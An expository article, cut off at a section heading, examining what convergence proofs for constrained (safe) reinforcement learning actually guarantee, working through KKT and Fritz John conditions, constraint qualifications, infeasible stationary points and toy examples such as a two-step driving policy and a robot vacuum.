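# What convergence proofs guarantee about safety when policies are trained under constraints

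## What a safety constraint and a convergence proof say

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. The policy acts, the outcome receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase that reward. In safe reinforcement learning, designers also assign a numerical cost to events they want to avoid, such as collisions, and look for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected cost at or below a chosen limit. Many algorithms for this come with a convergence proof, a mathematical argument that training settles down as the number of updates grows. Does such a proof guarantee that the trained policy is safe, even in the narrow sense of keeping its expected cost within the limit?

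What a convergence proof guarantees about safety depends on what converges and on what the researchers assumed. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) train a four-rotor drone to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They introduce their theorem by saying that the algorithm is "guaranteed to converge to policy that satisfies the constraints". The theorem itself is weaker, because it shows only that after any point in training, some later policy has a cost above the limit by no more than a chosen margin, however small. A run in which the cost came down to the limit once every thousand updates, and stayed well above it in between, would fit that conclusion. The theorem also requires the gradient of the cost, the direction in which the cost rises fastest as the policy's parameters change, to stay away from zero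 at every policy near or over the limit. Tan and colleagues therefore assume that some small change always makes an unsafe policy safer, which is a large part of what a safety proof for a neural network would have to establish.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each step $t$ the policy $\pi$ sees a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$, possibly at random. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and the step yields a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. The expected totals are

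$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the task is to maximize $J_R(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi)\le d$, where $d$ is the limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible.

For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state could be its position and a map of the room, and the actions could be directions of travel. It earns a reward of 1 for each patch of floor it cleans and incurs a cost of 1 each time it bumps into the furniture. With $d=2$, the constraint allows a discounted total of two bumps per run on average, so a single run can far exceed that total.

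### Linear in one description, nonconvex in another

One can describe a policy by what it does rather than by how it decides. Its occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr{}_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The expected reward is then a weighted sum, $J_R(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and the expected cost has the same form with $c$ in place of $r$. Both are linear in $\rho$. Not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of a policy, but the test is linear too. The entries must be nonnegative, and for every state $s$ the frequency of being there must match the frequency of arriving there:

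$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ holds the transition probabilities. These flow equations are necessary and sufficient, a known result that *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses to write the whole problem as a linear program. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) relies on the same convexity for continuous states and actions, with integrals in place of sums.

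Every local optimum of a linear program is also a global one, and a search for a feasible point can't get stuck at an infeasible one. But the linear program for a safe-training problem has one unknown for each pair of state and action. *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that this restricts it to problems in which one can list all the pairs. Nobody can list the states of a robot that sees through a camera, so practitioners use a neural network instead and adjust its weights, the policy parameters $\theta$, by following gradients.

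The expected cost is not linear in the policy's parameters, so the feasible set, which is convex in occupancy measures, may not be convex in parameters. Suppose the vacuum cleaner makes two random choices near a staircase. It drives to the top step with probability $p$ and, once there, rolls over the edge with probability $q$. A fall has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is $pq$ (ignoring discounting). Let the limit be 0.1. A robot with $p=1$ and $q=0$ always visits the top step and always turns back. A robot with $p=0$ and $q=1$ would roll over the edge but never goes near it. Both have an expected cost of zero. Averaging their parameters gives $p=q=\tfrac12$, and that robot falls in a quarter of its runs, which exceeds the limit. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives a robot that visits the top step in half its runs and always turns back, so its expected cost is zero.

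Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove the general point with a small CMDP in which the reward is nonconcave and the feasible set nonconvex. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, note that nonconvexity makes the problem NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. They therefore aim for local optima or, more generally, the KKT points defined below, as does most of the field.

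### Where training can come to rest

The quantity $g_i(\theta)=J_{C_i}(\theta)-d_i$ is the amount by which a policy exceeds its $i$-th limit. The policy is feasible when every $g_i(\theta)\le 0$, and the $i$-th constraint is tight when $g_i(\theta)=0$.

A stationary point of a function $F$ is a $\theta$ at which

$$\nabla F(\theta)=0,$$

so that no small change in the parameters improves $F$ to first order. The word means little until one knows which $F$ the researchers have in mind. If $F$ is the total squared violation, training can stop at an infeasible stationary point, where

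$$\sum_i\max\{g_i(\theta),0\}\,\nabla g_i(\theta)=0\quad\text{and}\quad g_i(\theta)>0\ \text{for some } i.$$

With a single constraint, this reduces to $J_C(\theta)>d$ and $\nabla J_C(\theta)=0$. The policy violates the constraint, and the gradient provides no direction for reducing $J_C(\theta)$.

A Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, or KKT point, is a $\theta$ for which there are finite multipliers $\lambda_i$ with

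$$\nabla J_R(\theta)=\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i(\theta),\qquad g_i(\theta)\le 0,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_i\,g_i(\theta)=0.$$

These conditions mean that the policy satisfies every constraint and that, to first order, no change to it raises the reward without also raising the cost on some tight constraint. The last equation sets the multiplier of every slack constraint to zero.

In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steer the policy onto the boundary $J_C=d$. They prove, for exact gradients and under regularity conditions, that the limit of any convergent run is stationary along that boundary. Such a point is feasible, but the reward and cost gradients may balance there with a negative $\lambda$, which the KKT conditions don't allow. In that case, moving inside the boundary would both lower the cost and raise the reward.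 Fan and colleagues therefore claim the KKT conditions only for limits that are also local maximizers.

A Fritz John point satisfies a weaker version of the same conditions. It is feasible, and there are nonnegative multipliers $\lambda_0,\lambda_1,\dots$, not all zero, with

$$\lambda_0\nabla J_R(\theta)=\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i(\theta),\qquad \lambda_i\,g_i(\theta)=0.$$

Every local optimum is a Fritz John point. When $\lambda_0>0$, dividing by it gives the KKT conditions. When $\lambda_0=0$, the reward drops out of the equation, and the remaining condition is only that no direction reduces all the tight constraints at once to first order, as Jia and Grimmer (2022) explain in *First-Order Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization*. Such a policy satisfies its constraints but could have any reward.

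Researchers rule out that case with a constraint qualification, a regularity condition on the constraints. The common one is the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification (MFCQ), which holds at $\theta$ if there is a direction $v$ with

$$\nabla g_i(\theta)^\top v<0\quad\text{for every tight constraint } i.$$

In other words, a small enough step along $v$ reduces every tight cost at once. With one constraint, MFCQ at a boundary policy amounts to $\nabla J_C(\theta)\neq 0$, since one can take $v=-\nabla J_C(\theta)$. MFCQ forces $\lambda_0>0$. If $\lambda_0$ were zero, then $\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i(\theta)=0$ with some $\lambda_i>0$ on a tight constraint, and taking the inner product with $v$ would make the left side strictly negative, a contradiction. Jia and Grimmer note that without MFCQ, the multipliers can grow without bound, so training may never satisfy the KKT conditions, even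 approximately, although the parameters converge.

Slater's condition is much easier to meet. It requires only that there is some policy $\bar\theta$ with

$$g_i(\bar\theta)<0\quad\text{for all } i,$$

one that satisfies every constraint with room to spare. A vacuum cleaner that stays in its dock will do. In a convex problem this is enough to make every optimum a KKT point. In policy parameters it is not, because Slater's condition concerns one policy somewhere in the space and MFCQ concerns the gradients at the place where training ends.

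### Feasible by definition

A KKT point satisfies the inequality $g_i(\theta)\le 0$ by definition. A proof that training converges to a KKT point of the CMDP is therefore also a proof that the limiting policy satisfies its constraint, so it is a mistake to object that the policy might be a KKT point and still be unsafe. It is better to question the assumptions used to prove that the limit is a KKT point.

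A general theorem from optimization shows why those assumptions are needed. In *A novel augmented Lagrangian method of multipliers for optimization*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021) prove, without assuming a constraint qualification, that their method stops at an approximate KKT point, an approximate singular stationary point (a Fritz John point with $\lambda_0=0$), or an approximate infeasible stationary point. Guaranteeing a KKT point therefore requires ruling out the other two. MFCQ at feasible policies rules out the singular points but not the infeasible ones, which are the ones that matter for safety.

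Yu and colleagues exclude infeasible stationary points either by starting training from a feasible policy or by assuming that every stationary point of the constraint violation is feasible. They write that if neither condition holds, the limit may be an infeasible stationary point. *Fused Constrained Policy Reuse Optimization for Wireless Resource Allocation* (2026) uses a feasible start for the same purpose, together with Slater's condition. Mestres and colleagues assume MFCQ at every feasible policy. At every infeasible one, they assume Slater's condition for the small problem that determines the next update. Tan and colleagues' assumption of a nonvanishing cost gradient also excludes infeasible stationary points.

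A stationary point of the Lagrangian carries no such assurance. With one constraint, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,(J_C(\theta)-d),$$

and setting its gradient in $\theta$ to zero gives $\nabla J_R(\theta)=\lambda\nabla J_C(\theta)$. The limit $d$ has vanished. For a fixed multiplier, training comes to rest at the same policies whether the vacuum cleaner may bump twice or two hundred times. Feasibility has to come from the multiplier, which a typical algorithm updates by $\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\theta)-d)\}$ with a step size $\eta>0$. If $\lambda$ stops moving under this rule, then $J_C(\theta)\le d$, because any violation would push it higher. Many algorithms also cap $\lambda$, however, and then it can rest at the cap while the violation persists. Yu and colleagues give this projection of the multiplier as the reason why a saddle point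 of the Lagrangian, the target of many multiplier methods, might not be a stationary point of the original CMDP.

Penalty functions, which subtract a penalty for violation from the reward, have a similar weakness. *Penalty methods to compute stationary solutions in constrained optimization problems* (Mohammadi, 2022) considers the quadratic penalty, which in the present notation means maximizing $J_R(\theta)-w\max\{J_C(\theta)-d,0\}^2$ for some weight $w$. At a feasible policy the penalty and its gradient are both zero, so the policy can be stationary only if $\nabla J_R(\theta)=0$. If no feasible policy meets that condition, every stationary point is infeasible, whatever the weight. For example, when maximizing $x$ subject to $x\le 1$, the penalized optimum is $x=1+\frac{1}{2w}$, which is 1.05 for $w=10$ and 1.0005 for $w=1000$, so the violation shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches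 zero. Dropping the square allows exact feasibility at a finite weight, but even then a stationary point satisfies the original conditions only if it is feasible.

### Four questions for a convergence proof

Proofs in this field differ in so many technical details that it helps to put the same four questions to each.

1. Which object converges? It may be the last iterate (the final policy), an average over the run, or the dual value, which is the number that tuning the multipliers produces and not a policy at all. Ding and colleagues bound the violation averaged over $T$ updates by a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. Policies that alternate between costs of $d+1$ and $d-1$ have an average violation of zero, and half of them break the limit. *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (2025) calls this kind of constraint satisfaction weak for exactly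 that reason. One should also ask which problem the limit solves. In *CSPO* (2026), training approaches an approximate KKT point of a surrogate problem, so feasibility there is feasibility for the surrogate constraint, up to a tolerance.

2. Did the researchers prove feasibility or assume it? Sometimes a single adjective settles the matter. The main convergence result in *A condensing approach for linear-quadratic optimization with geometric constraints* (2025) covers each "feasible accumulation point" of the run, and the surrounding text admits that a limit need not be feasible. *An Augmented Lagrangian Method for Optimization Problems with Structured Geometric Constraints* (2021) describes this as a drawback of all penalty-type methods in nonconvex problems. Neither is about reinforcement learning, but algorithms for safe training borrow heavily from this family.

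3. Can anyone check the assumptions before training? To verify Slater's condition one exhibits a cautious policy. To verify a feasible start one runs the initial policy many times and estimates its cost, which gives statistical confidence at least. MFCQ on the whole feasible set, or a cost gradient that never vanishes, is a claim about every setting of perhaps millions of weights, and no practical test could confirm it in advance. *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* describes the qualifications that nonconvex problems typically need as "very demanding".

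4. Does the guarantee cover the policies used during training? A statement about the limit leaves every earlier policy free to violate the constraint. Tan and colleagues can accept that, since their drone trains entirely in simulation and a simulated crash harms nobody. A robot that learns in a real building is another matter. Yu and colleagues state plainly that their algorithm does not guarantee safe exploration. Mestres and colleagues do want every update to respect the limit, but they must estimate costs from a finite number of runs, so they guarantee it with a probability that the user chooses and not with certainty.

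## How a converged policy can violate its constraint

A problem can have plenty of safe policies while training settles on an unsafe one. One parameter is enough to show how.

An agent acts twice. Each time it takes action 1 with probability $p$ and action 0 otherwise, and it uses the same $p$ the second time whatever it did the first time. One can picture a car behind a cyclist, with action 1 for holding back and action 0 for pulling out. Holding back twice costs 0, pulling out twice costs 0.5, and switching halfway, in either order, costs 1. Each action 0 earns a reward of 0.5. Without discounting, the expected cost and reward are

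$$J_C(p)=0.5(1-p)^2+2p(1-p)=0.5+p-1.5p^2,\qquad J_R(p)=1-p.$$

Let the limit be $d=0.2$. Solving $J_C(p)=0.2$ gives $p=(1+\sqrt{2.8})/3\approx 0.891$, and only policies with $p$ at or above that value are feasible. The best feasible reward is therefore about 0.109.

| $p$ | Reward | Cost | Slope of the cost, $1-3p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
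| 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.891 | 0.109 | 0.2 | −1.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The cost rises until $p=1/3$ and then falls. Suppose training ignores the reward and uses only gradient descent on the cost, with the update $p\leftarrow p-0.1(1-3p)$ and $p$ clipped to $[0,1]$. Each update then increases the distance from $1/3$ by 30%. A run starting at $p=0.35$ becomes feasible after fourteen updates. A run starting at $p=0.30$ reaches $p=0$ after nine and stays there, with a cost of 0.5, two and a half times the limit.

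The policy $p=0$ is an infeasible stationary point. The slope of the cost there is 1, but $p$ can't go below 0, so no small change reduces the violation. A network would typically produce $p$ from an unbounded number $\theta$ through the logistic function $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of the cost in $\theta$ is then $(1-3p)\,p(1-p)$, which shrinks to zero as $\theta$ goes to minus infinity. Training slows, the cost levels off near 0.5, and the learning curve looks like that of any converged run. The peak at $p=1/3$ is also stationary, but a little noise in the updates is enough to move a run away from it. Leaving $p=0$ is much harder, because every policy between 0 and 2/3 has a higher cost. An algorithm that accepts only changes that lower the cost would have to jump past $p=2/3$ in a single step.

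Checking the usual regularity conditions would not reveal the violation. Slater's condition holds, since $p=1$ has a cost of 0, which is 0.2 below the limit. MFCQ holds at every feasible policy, since the cost constraint is tight only at $p\approx0.891$, where its slope is −1.67. That policy is the problem's only KKT point, with a multiplier of about 0.6, and the global optimum. But these facts concern only feasible policies, and the run that started at 0.30 never got near one.

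Yu and colleagues rule out such an outcome with two assumptions, but only the feasible start can hold in this example. A multiplier on the cost doesn't move a run away from $p=0$, because the reward and the cost both favor a smaller $p$ there. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), which trains with such a multiplier, notes that the limit may not be feasible without one of its assumptions. Designers who first trained for reward alone and then added the constraint would begin constrained training at exactly $p=0$.

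The agent gets trapped because of how $p$ parameterizes the policy. If it could toss a biased coin before each run, playing $p=1$ with probability $w$ and $p=0$ otherwise, its expected cost would be $0.5(1-w)$. Raising $w$ would then move the agent in a straight line through the space of occupancy measures, and the cost would fall steadily. Changing $p$ itself passes through intermediate values, where the agent sometimes plays the mixed pairs of actions, which have the highest cost.

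### When no multiplier exists

In the running example, the difficulty was to reach the feasible set. There are also problems in which the solution itself fails the KKT conditions, so that no algorithm can converge to a KKT point. The standard small case is to minimize $x$ subject to $x^2\le 0$. Only $x=0$ satisfies the constraint, so it is the optimum. The KKT conditions require a finite $\lambda\ge0$ with

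$$1+\lambda\cdot 2x=0,$$

and at $x=0$ this reads $1=0$. No multiplier exists. The Fritz John condition, $\lambda_0\cdot1+\lambda_1\cdot 2x=0$, does hold at $x=0$ with $\lambda_0=0$ and $\lambda_1=1$, as it would if the task were to maximize $x$.

Relaxing the constraint to $x^2\le\delta$ moves the optimum to $x=-\sqrt\delta$, where the multiplier is $\lambda=1/(2\sqrt\delta)$. The multiplier grows as $\delta$ shrinks, from 5 at $\delta=0.01$ to 50 at $\delta=0.0001$ and 500 at $\delta=0.000001$. It measures how fast the best objective improves as the constraint loosens, and at $\delta=0$ that rate is infinite, so no finite multiplier exists.

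An algorithm that caps its multiplier at a finite $\Lambda$ can't exactly solve the problem of minimizing $x$ subject to $x^2 \le 0$. With the multiplier at its cap, the minimum of $x+\Lambda x^2$ is at $x=-1/(2\Lambda)$, which violates the constraint by $1/(4\Lambda^2)$. A cap of 10, for example, leaves a violation of 0.0025. A penalty proportional to the violation, rather than to its square, leaves the same violation when its weight is $\Lambda$.

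### A limit of zero

The situation in this toy problem also arises in ordinary safe training. For example, if a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each collision and its designers want it never to collide, the natural limit is $d=0$.

Suppose that every cost is nonnegative and the limit is zero. Then $J_C(\theta)\ge0$ for every policy, and a feasible policy has $J_C(\theta)=0$, the lowest value possible. Every feasible policy is therefore a global minimizer of the cost. If its parameters lie in the interior of the allowed range, so that training can move them in any direction, and if the cost is differentiable, then

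$$\nabla J_C(\theta)=0.$$

The constraint is tight and its gradient is zero, so MFCQ fails at all of these policies. Slater's condition also fails because no policy has a negative cost.

The KKT conditions then reduce to $\nabla J_R(\theta)=0$. Even the best policy that never collides does not satisfy them if it is on the edge of the collision-free region and could earn more reward by taking a small risk. By contrast, every feasible policy satisfies the Fritz John conditions with $\lambda_0=0$, including one that keeps a robot vacuum cleaner in its dock. In this setting, a proof that training converges to a Fritz John point would guarantee safety as the constraint defines it, but would guarantee nothing about reward.

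The argument applies only when the parameters are in the interior of their range. In the running example with $d=0$, the only feasible policy is $p=1$, at the edge of the range. MFCQ fails there even though the slope of the cost is −2, because it requires a single direction that both lowers the cost, which means raising $p$, and moves away from the bound, which means lowering $p$. If $p$ is instead a logistic function of $\theta$, no finite $\theta$ gives $p=1$, so no parameter value is feasible and training can only approach zero cost. This is also true of any network that gives every action some positive probability, provided that the policy can reach a state where some action is costly.

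Setting the limit slightly above zero can restore MFCQ, but the multiplier may then be large. In the toy problem, it grows like one over the square root of the slack as the slack shrinks.

### Two possible outcomes

Optimization researchers have worked out what can be guaranteed for smooth nonconvex problems without assuming away any of these difficulties. In *On the complexity of finding first-order critical points in constrained nonlinear optimization*, Cartis, Gould and Toint (2012) analyze a two-phase method for minimizing an objective under constraints. The first phase ignores the objective and reduces the total violation until it is either small enough or stationary to within a tolerance. If the violation is still too large, the method stops and reports local infeasibility. Otherwise, the second phase sets a target just below the current objective value, takes a short step that reduces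 the combined distance from the target and from feasibility, lowers the target and repeats.

In the running example, with $p$ confined to its range, the first phase would move $p$ from 0.2 to 0. The violation there is 0.3, so the second phase would never begin. Cartis and colleagues write that this outcome is undesirable but "cannot be avoided by any algorithm not relying on global minimization".

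They also claimed that the method needs at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations to reach a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the same order as without constraints. Part of that claim was wrong. In *Corrigendum* (2014), Cartis, Gould and Toint report that one of their lemmas was false, and that their extension to inequality constraints had overlooked the condition that slack constraints have zero multipliers. The corrected theorem keeps the $1/\varepsilon^2$ but weakens what the method finds. It ends either at an approximate stationary point of the violation or at a nearly feasible point where, in the present notation,

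$$\Big\|\nabla J_R(\theta)-\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i(\theta)\Big\|\le\varepsilon\,\|(\lambda,1)\|,$$

with a similar allowance for the products $\lambda_i g_i(\theta)$. The permitted error grows with the multipliers. For the problem of minimizing $x$ subject to $x^2\le0$, the left side at $x=0$ equals 1 whatever the multiplier. An unscaled test with a tolerance of 0.001 would reject the point, whereas the scaled test accepts it with a multiplier of 1,000. So a scaled guarantee can describe a policy that is nowhere near satisfying the KKT conditions as most readers would understand them.

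Birgin, Gardenghi and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation Complexity for Nonlinear Constrained Optimization Using Unscaled KKT Conditions*, remove the scaling, which raises the bound on the number of evaluations. With only first derivatives, the bound ranges from order $1/\varepsilon^3$ to order $1/\varepsilon^5$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, that is between a million and ten billion evaluations, compared with ten thousand for the scaled version. Their method, too, can end at an infeasible critical point.

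What they add is a closer look at runs that stop with a tiny violation and an even tinier gradient. Such a run is not stuck far from safety, but it has not found a KKT point either. Birgin and colleagues show that it points to a degeneracy in the constraints, and that the strictness of the stopping test determines which one. With a moderately strict test, if such stops recur as the tolerances shrink together, MFCQ must fail at the feasible point they approach. With the strictest test, the Łojasiewicz inequality must fail there. For the total squared violation $V$, this inequality says that near a feasible point

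$$V(\theta)^\tau\le\kappa\,\|\nabla V(\theta)\|\qquad\text{for some }\tau\in(0,1)\text{ and }\kappa>0,$$

so that the gradient can't die out much faster than the violation itself. This is a mild requirement. For the constraint $x^2\le0$, the squared violation is $x^4$ with gradient $4x^3$, and the inequality holds with $\tau=3/4$, although MFCQ fails. The method can then keep producing approximate KKT points such as $x=-0.01$ with a multiplier of 50, each slightly infeasible, on the way to a limit that is not a KKT point at all.

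The inequality is local, however. It concerns the neighborhood of feasible policies and does nothing about the trap at $p=0$.

### Starting from a feasible policy

One way to avoid the infeasible outcome is never to leave the feasible set. Jia and Grimmer assume that a feasible starting point is known, and that the cost and the negative of the reward become convex once one adds a large enough quadratic, as any function with bounded curvature does. With one constraint $g(\theta)\le0$, each update approximately solves

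$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta)-\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2\le0.$$

For large enough $\rho$, this problem is convex. A simple inner loop solves it by taking a step to reduce the constraint function whenever it exceeds a tolerance $\tau$, and a step to improve the objective otherwise.

The quadratic in the constraint serves as a safety margin. If the inner loop satisfies the constraint up to $\tau$, the next policy has

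$$g(\theta_{k+1})\le\tau-\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2,$$

and this is at most zero unless the step was very short. Jia and Grimmer choose $\tau$ so that a step that short can occur only when the run is already close to an approximate Fritz John point. Until then, every policy that the outer loop produces is feasible. They prove that the run finds such a point within order $1/\varepsilon^4$ gradient evaluations, with no constraint qualification. If a stronger, uniform version of MFCQ holds for the problems solved at each update, the point is an approximate KKT point.

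The cost in the running example has curvature −3, so $\rho=4$ is large enough. Starting at $p=1$ and solving each problem exactly, the method moves to 0.902 and then to 0.8913, with costs of 0.181 and 0.1998, and approaches the optimum without violating the constraint. Starting at $p=0$, it can't take a step, because no $p$ in the range satisfies the first problem's constraint, $0.3+p+0.5p^2\le0$.

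When the limit is zero, starting from a feasible policy doesn't help either. The constraint becomes $J_C(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2\le0$, and since neither term can be negative, the only solution is $\theta=\theta_k$. The vacuum cleaner that starts in its dock therefore stays there. This is consistent with the theorem because staying in the dock is a Fritz John point.

Jia and Grimmer also tested how often constraint qualifications fail in practice, using a signal processing problem. The task was to recover a list of 120 numbers, 30 of them nonzero, from 120 noisy measurements that had lost their signs. To favor lists with few nonzero entries, the constraint limited the sum, over all entries, of a function called SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation). SCAD grows with an entry's size at first, then levels off at exactly 3 for any entry larger than 2. The sum for a list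 containing only zeros and these large entries is therefore a multiple of 3. If the limit equals that sum, the constraint is tight, small changes to the large entries don't affect it, and MFCQ fails.

In one experiment, the budget ranged from 60 to 120, with 30 random problems solved at each setting. When the budget was a multiple of three, the multipliers diverged on roughly 5 to 10% of the problems. In a further test with a budget of 90, they diverged in three of 50 runs. One of those three runs met the Fritz John conditions to within about 0.001 but missed the KKT conditions by about 0.5. With a budget of 91, where a constraint qualification provably holds, the multipliers settled near 10 in the run the paper shows.

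The failures were occasional, even at the settings that allow them, and a small change in the budget prevented them. But someone who wanted at most 30 large entries would choose a budget of 90, much as someone who wanted no collisions would choose zero. The experiment also used exact gradients. Reinforcement learning would need a version for noisy gradients, which Jia and Grimmer leave to future work.

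### Starting from an infeasible one

Often no feasible policy is known when training starts. Li and Milz (2026), in *A Feasible-Direction-Type Method for Nonconvex Optimization with Infeasible Starts*, require neither a feasible starting point nor MFCQ. Their main step improves the objective without making any violated inequality worse. A separate routine reduces the violation whenever it is large compared with the remaining error in the Fritz John conditions.

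The proof rests on what they assume about this routine. Write $\|g^+(\theta)\|$ for the size of the violation. From every allowed $\theta$, feasible or not, the routine must produce a $\hat\theta$ with

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta\|\le\kappa\,\|g^+(\theta)\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|g^+(\hat\theta)\|\le\eta\,\|g^+(\theta)\|,$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed constant and $\eta$ a fixed factor below 1. It must cut the violation by a set fraction without moving far. Li and Milz show how much this contains. If one applies the routine over and over, the moves shrink like a geometric series, so the points converge, and their limit is feasible and lies within $\kappa\|g^+(\theta)\|/(1-\eta)$ of the start. The assumption therefore implies that a feasible policy exists, and that every slightly unsafe policy has a feasible one nearby.

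Given such a routine, they prove that within order $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations the run reaches a point whose constraint violation and Fritz John error are both at most $\varepsilon$. The bound applies to the best point found so far, not the last one.

The running example satisfies the assumption on paper. A routine that sends every infeasible $p$ straight to 0.891 meets both inequalities with $\kappa=3$. To write that routine, though, one would already have to know a feasible policy. The routines that Li and Milz analyze instead follow gradients of the squared violation, or a linearized model of it, and for these they assume a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. With $v(\theta)=\tfrac12\|g^+(\theta)\|^2$, it requires a constant $\mu>0$ such that

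$$\|\nabla v(\theta)\|^2\ge2\mu\,v(\theta)$$

for every allowed $\theta$, where at a bound one counts only the part of the downhill direction that the bound permits. At $p=0$ the permitted part is zero while $v=0.045$, so the condition fails. It must fail wherever there is an infeasible stationary point, and it is in effect a stricter, quantitative form of the assumption that there are none.

A limit of zero remains a problem even without MFCQ. Where the gradient of a smooth cost vanishes at the feasible policies, the cost grows at most with the square of the distance from them. A policy at a small distance $r$ may then have a violation of order $r^2$, so the distance divided by the violation has no upper bound, contrary to what the routine implies. For example, under the constraint $x^2\le0$, a violation of 0.0001 puts $x$ at a distance of 0.01, a hundred times the violation. Relaxing the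 constraint to $x^2\le\delta$ restores the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. However, with the squared violation written as above, $\mu$ is at most $4\delta$, up to a factor that does not depend on $\delta$, so the guaranteed progress slows as the limit becomes stricter.

Li and Milz's method does handle some degenerate problems. In one, a model of a drinking-water network, the solution satisfies the KKT conditions but MFCQ fails, and the set of valid multipliers has no upper bound. The widely used solver IPOPT reported success on this problem with multipliers as large as $5\times10^{11}$ and an error of 0.29 in the KKT conditions. Li and Milz's method returned multipliers of about 0.6 and errors below 0.0001. The three versions of their routine met the tolerances on 75 to 82% of 344 standard test problems and ran out of iterations or time on the rest.

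### Why local methods need such a condition

To guarantee a feasible result, a method that uses only local information needs an assumption such as a feasible start, a cost gradient that never vanishes at an unsafe policy, or a reliable repair routine. To see why, suppose the cost curve in the running example is replaced beyond $p=1/3$ by a flat line at 0.667. The new curve joins the old one smoothly, but no policy is feasible any more. A method that starts at $p=0.30$ and follows the cost down to $p=0$ computes the same costs and slopes in both problems, so it must return the same answer. It could not have done better in the altered problem, but in the original it has missed every safe policy. Analyzing the method's steps cannot distinguish the two problems, so a proof that it ends at a feasible policy has to exclude one of them by assumption.

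A real CMDP can have a cost curve like the altered one. If an agent acts many times with the same $p$, and its cost depends on how often it chose action 1, we can choose the costs to bring $J_C(p)$ as close as we like to any continuous curve.

The alternative is to search globally. This is easy with one parameter, since trying $p=0,\,0.1,\,0.2$ and so on finds a feasible policy at 0.9. With ten copies of the example, each with its own $p$ and its own limit of 0.2, a random choice of all ten probabilities is feasible only about once in four billion tries. Combining random starts with descent on the costs works better. Each copy then escapes the trap with probability 2/3, so all ten escape in about 1.7% of runs, which takes about sixty restarts on average. With a hundred copies, the chance falls to about $2\times10^{-18}$, so restarts are impractical too.

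This failure is at least easy to detect. At $p=0$ the agent pulls out twice in every run and every run has a cost of exactly 0.5, so one test of the trained policy would show that it breaks the limit.

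## Reward Constrained Policy Optimization and other multiplier methods

The trap at $p=0$ caught a run that followed the cost alone. Most training methods follow the reward and the cost together, using a multiplier to set how heavily the cost counts. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor give a well-known convergence proof for this approach in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their method repeats two updates:

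$$\theta_{k+1}=\Gamma_\theta\big[\theta_k+\alpha_k\nabla_\theta L(\theta_k,\lambda_k)\big],\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\Gamma_\lambda\big[\lambda_k+\beta_k\,(J_C(\theta_k)-d)\big],$$

where $L$ is the Lagrangian $J_R-\lambda(J_C-d)$. The first update moves the policy uphill on the Lagrangian. The second raises the multiplier while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. The operator $\Gamma_\theta$ returns the parameters to a bounded convex set if they leave it, and $\Gamma_\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and a cap $\lambda_{\max}$.

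The step sizes shrink during training, subject to

$$\sum_k\alpha_k=\sum_k\beta_k=\infty,\qquad \sum_k(\alpha_k^2+\beta_k^2)<\infty,\qquad \beta_k/\alpha_k\to0.$$

The step sizes have infinite sums, so the policy and the multiplier can travel any distance, and their squares have finite sums, so the noise in the gradient estimates averages out. The last condition puts the policy on a faster timescale than the multiplier, so the policy has time to settle before $\lambda$ changes noticeably. One can then analyze the policy as if $\lambda$ were fixed, and $\lambda$ as if the policy had already settled at $\theta(\lambda)$.

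### Where feasibility enters the proof

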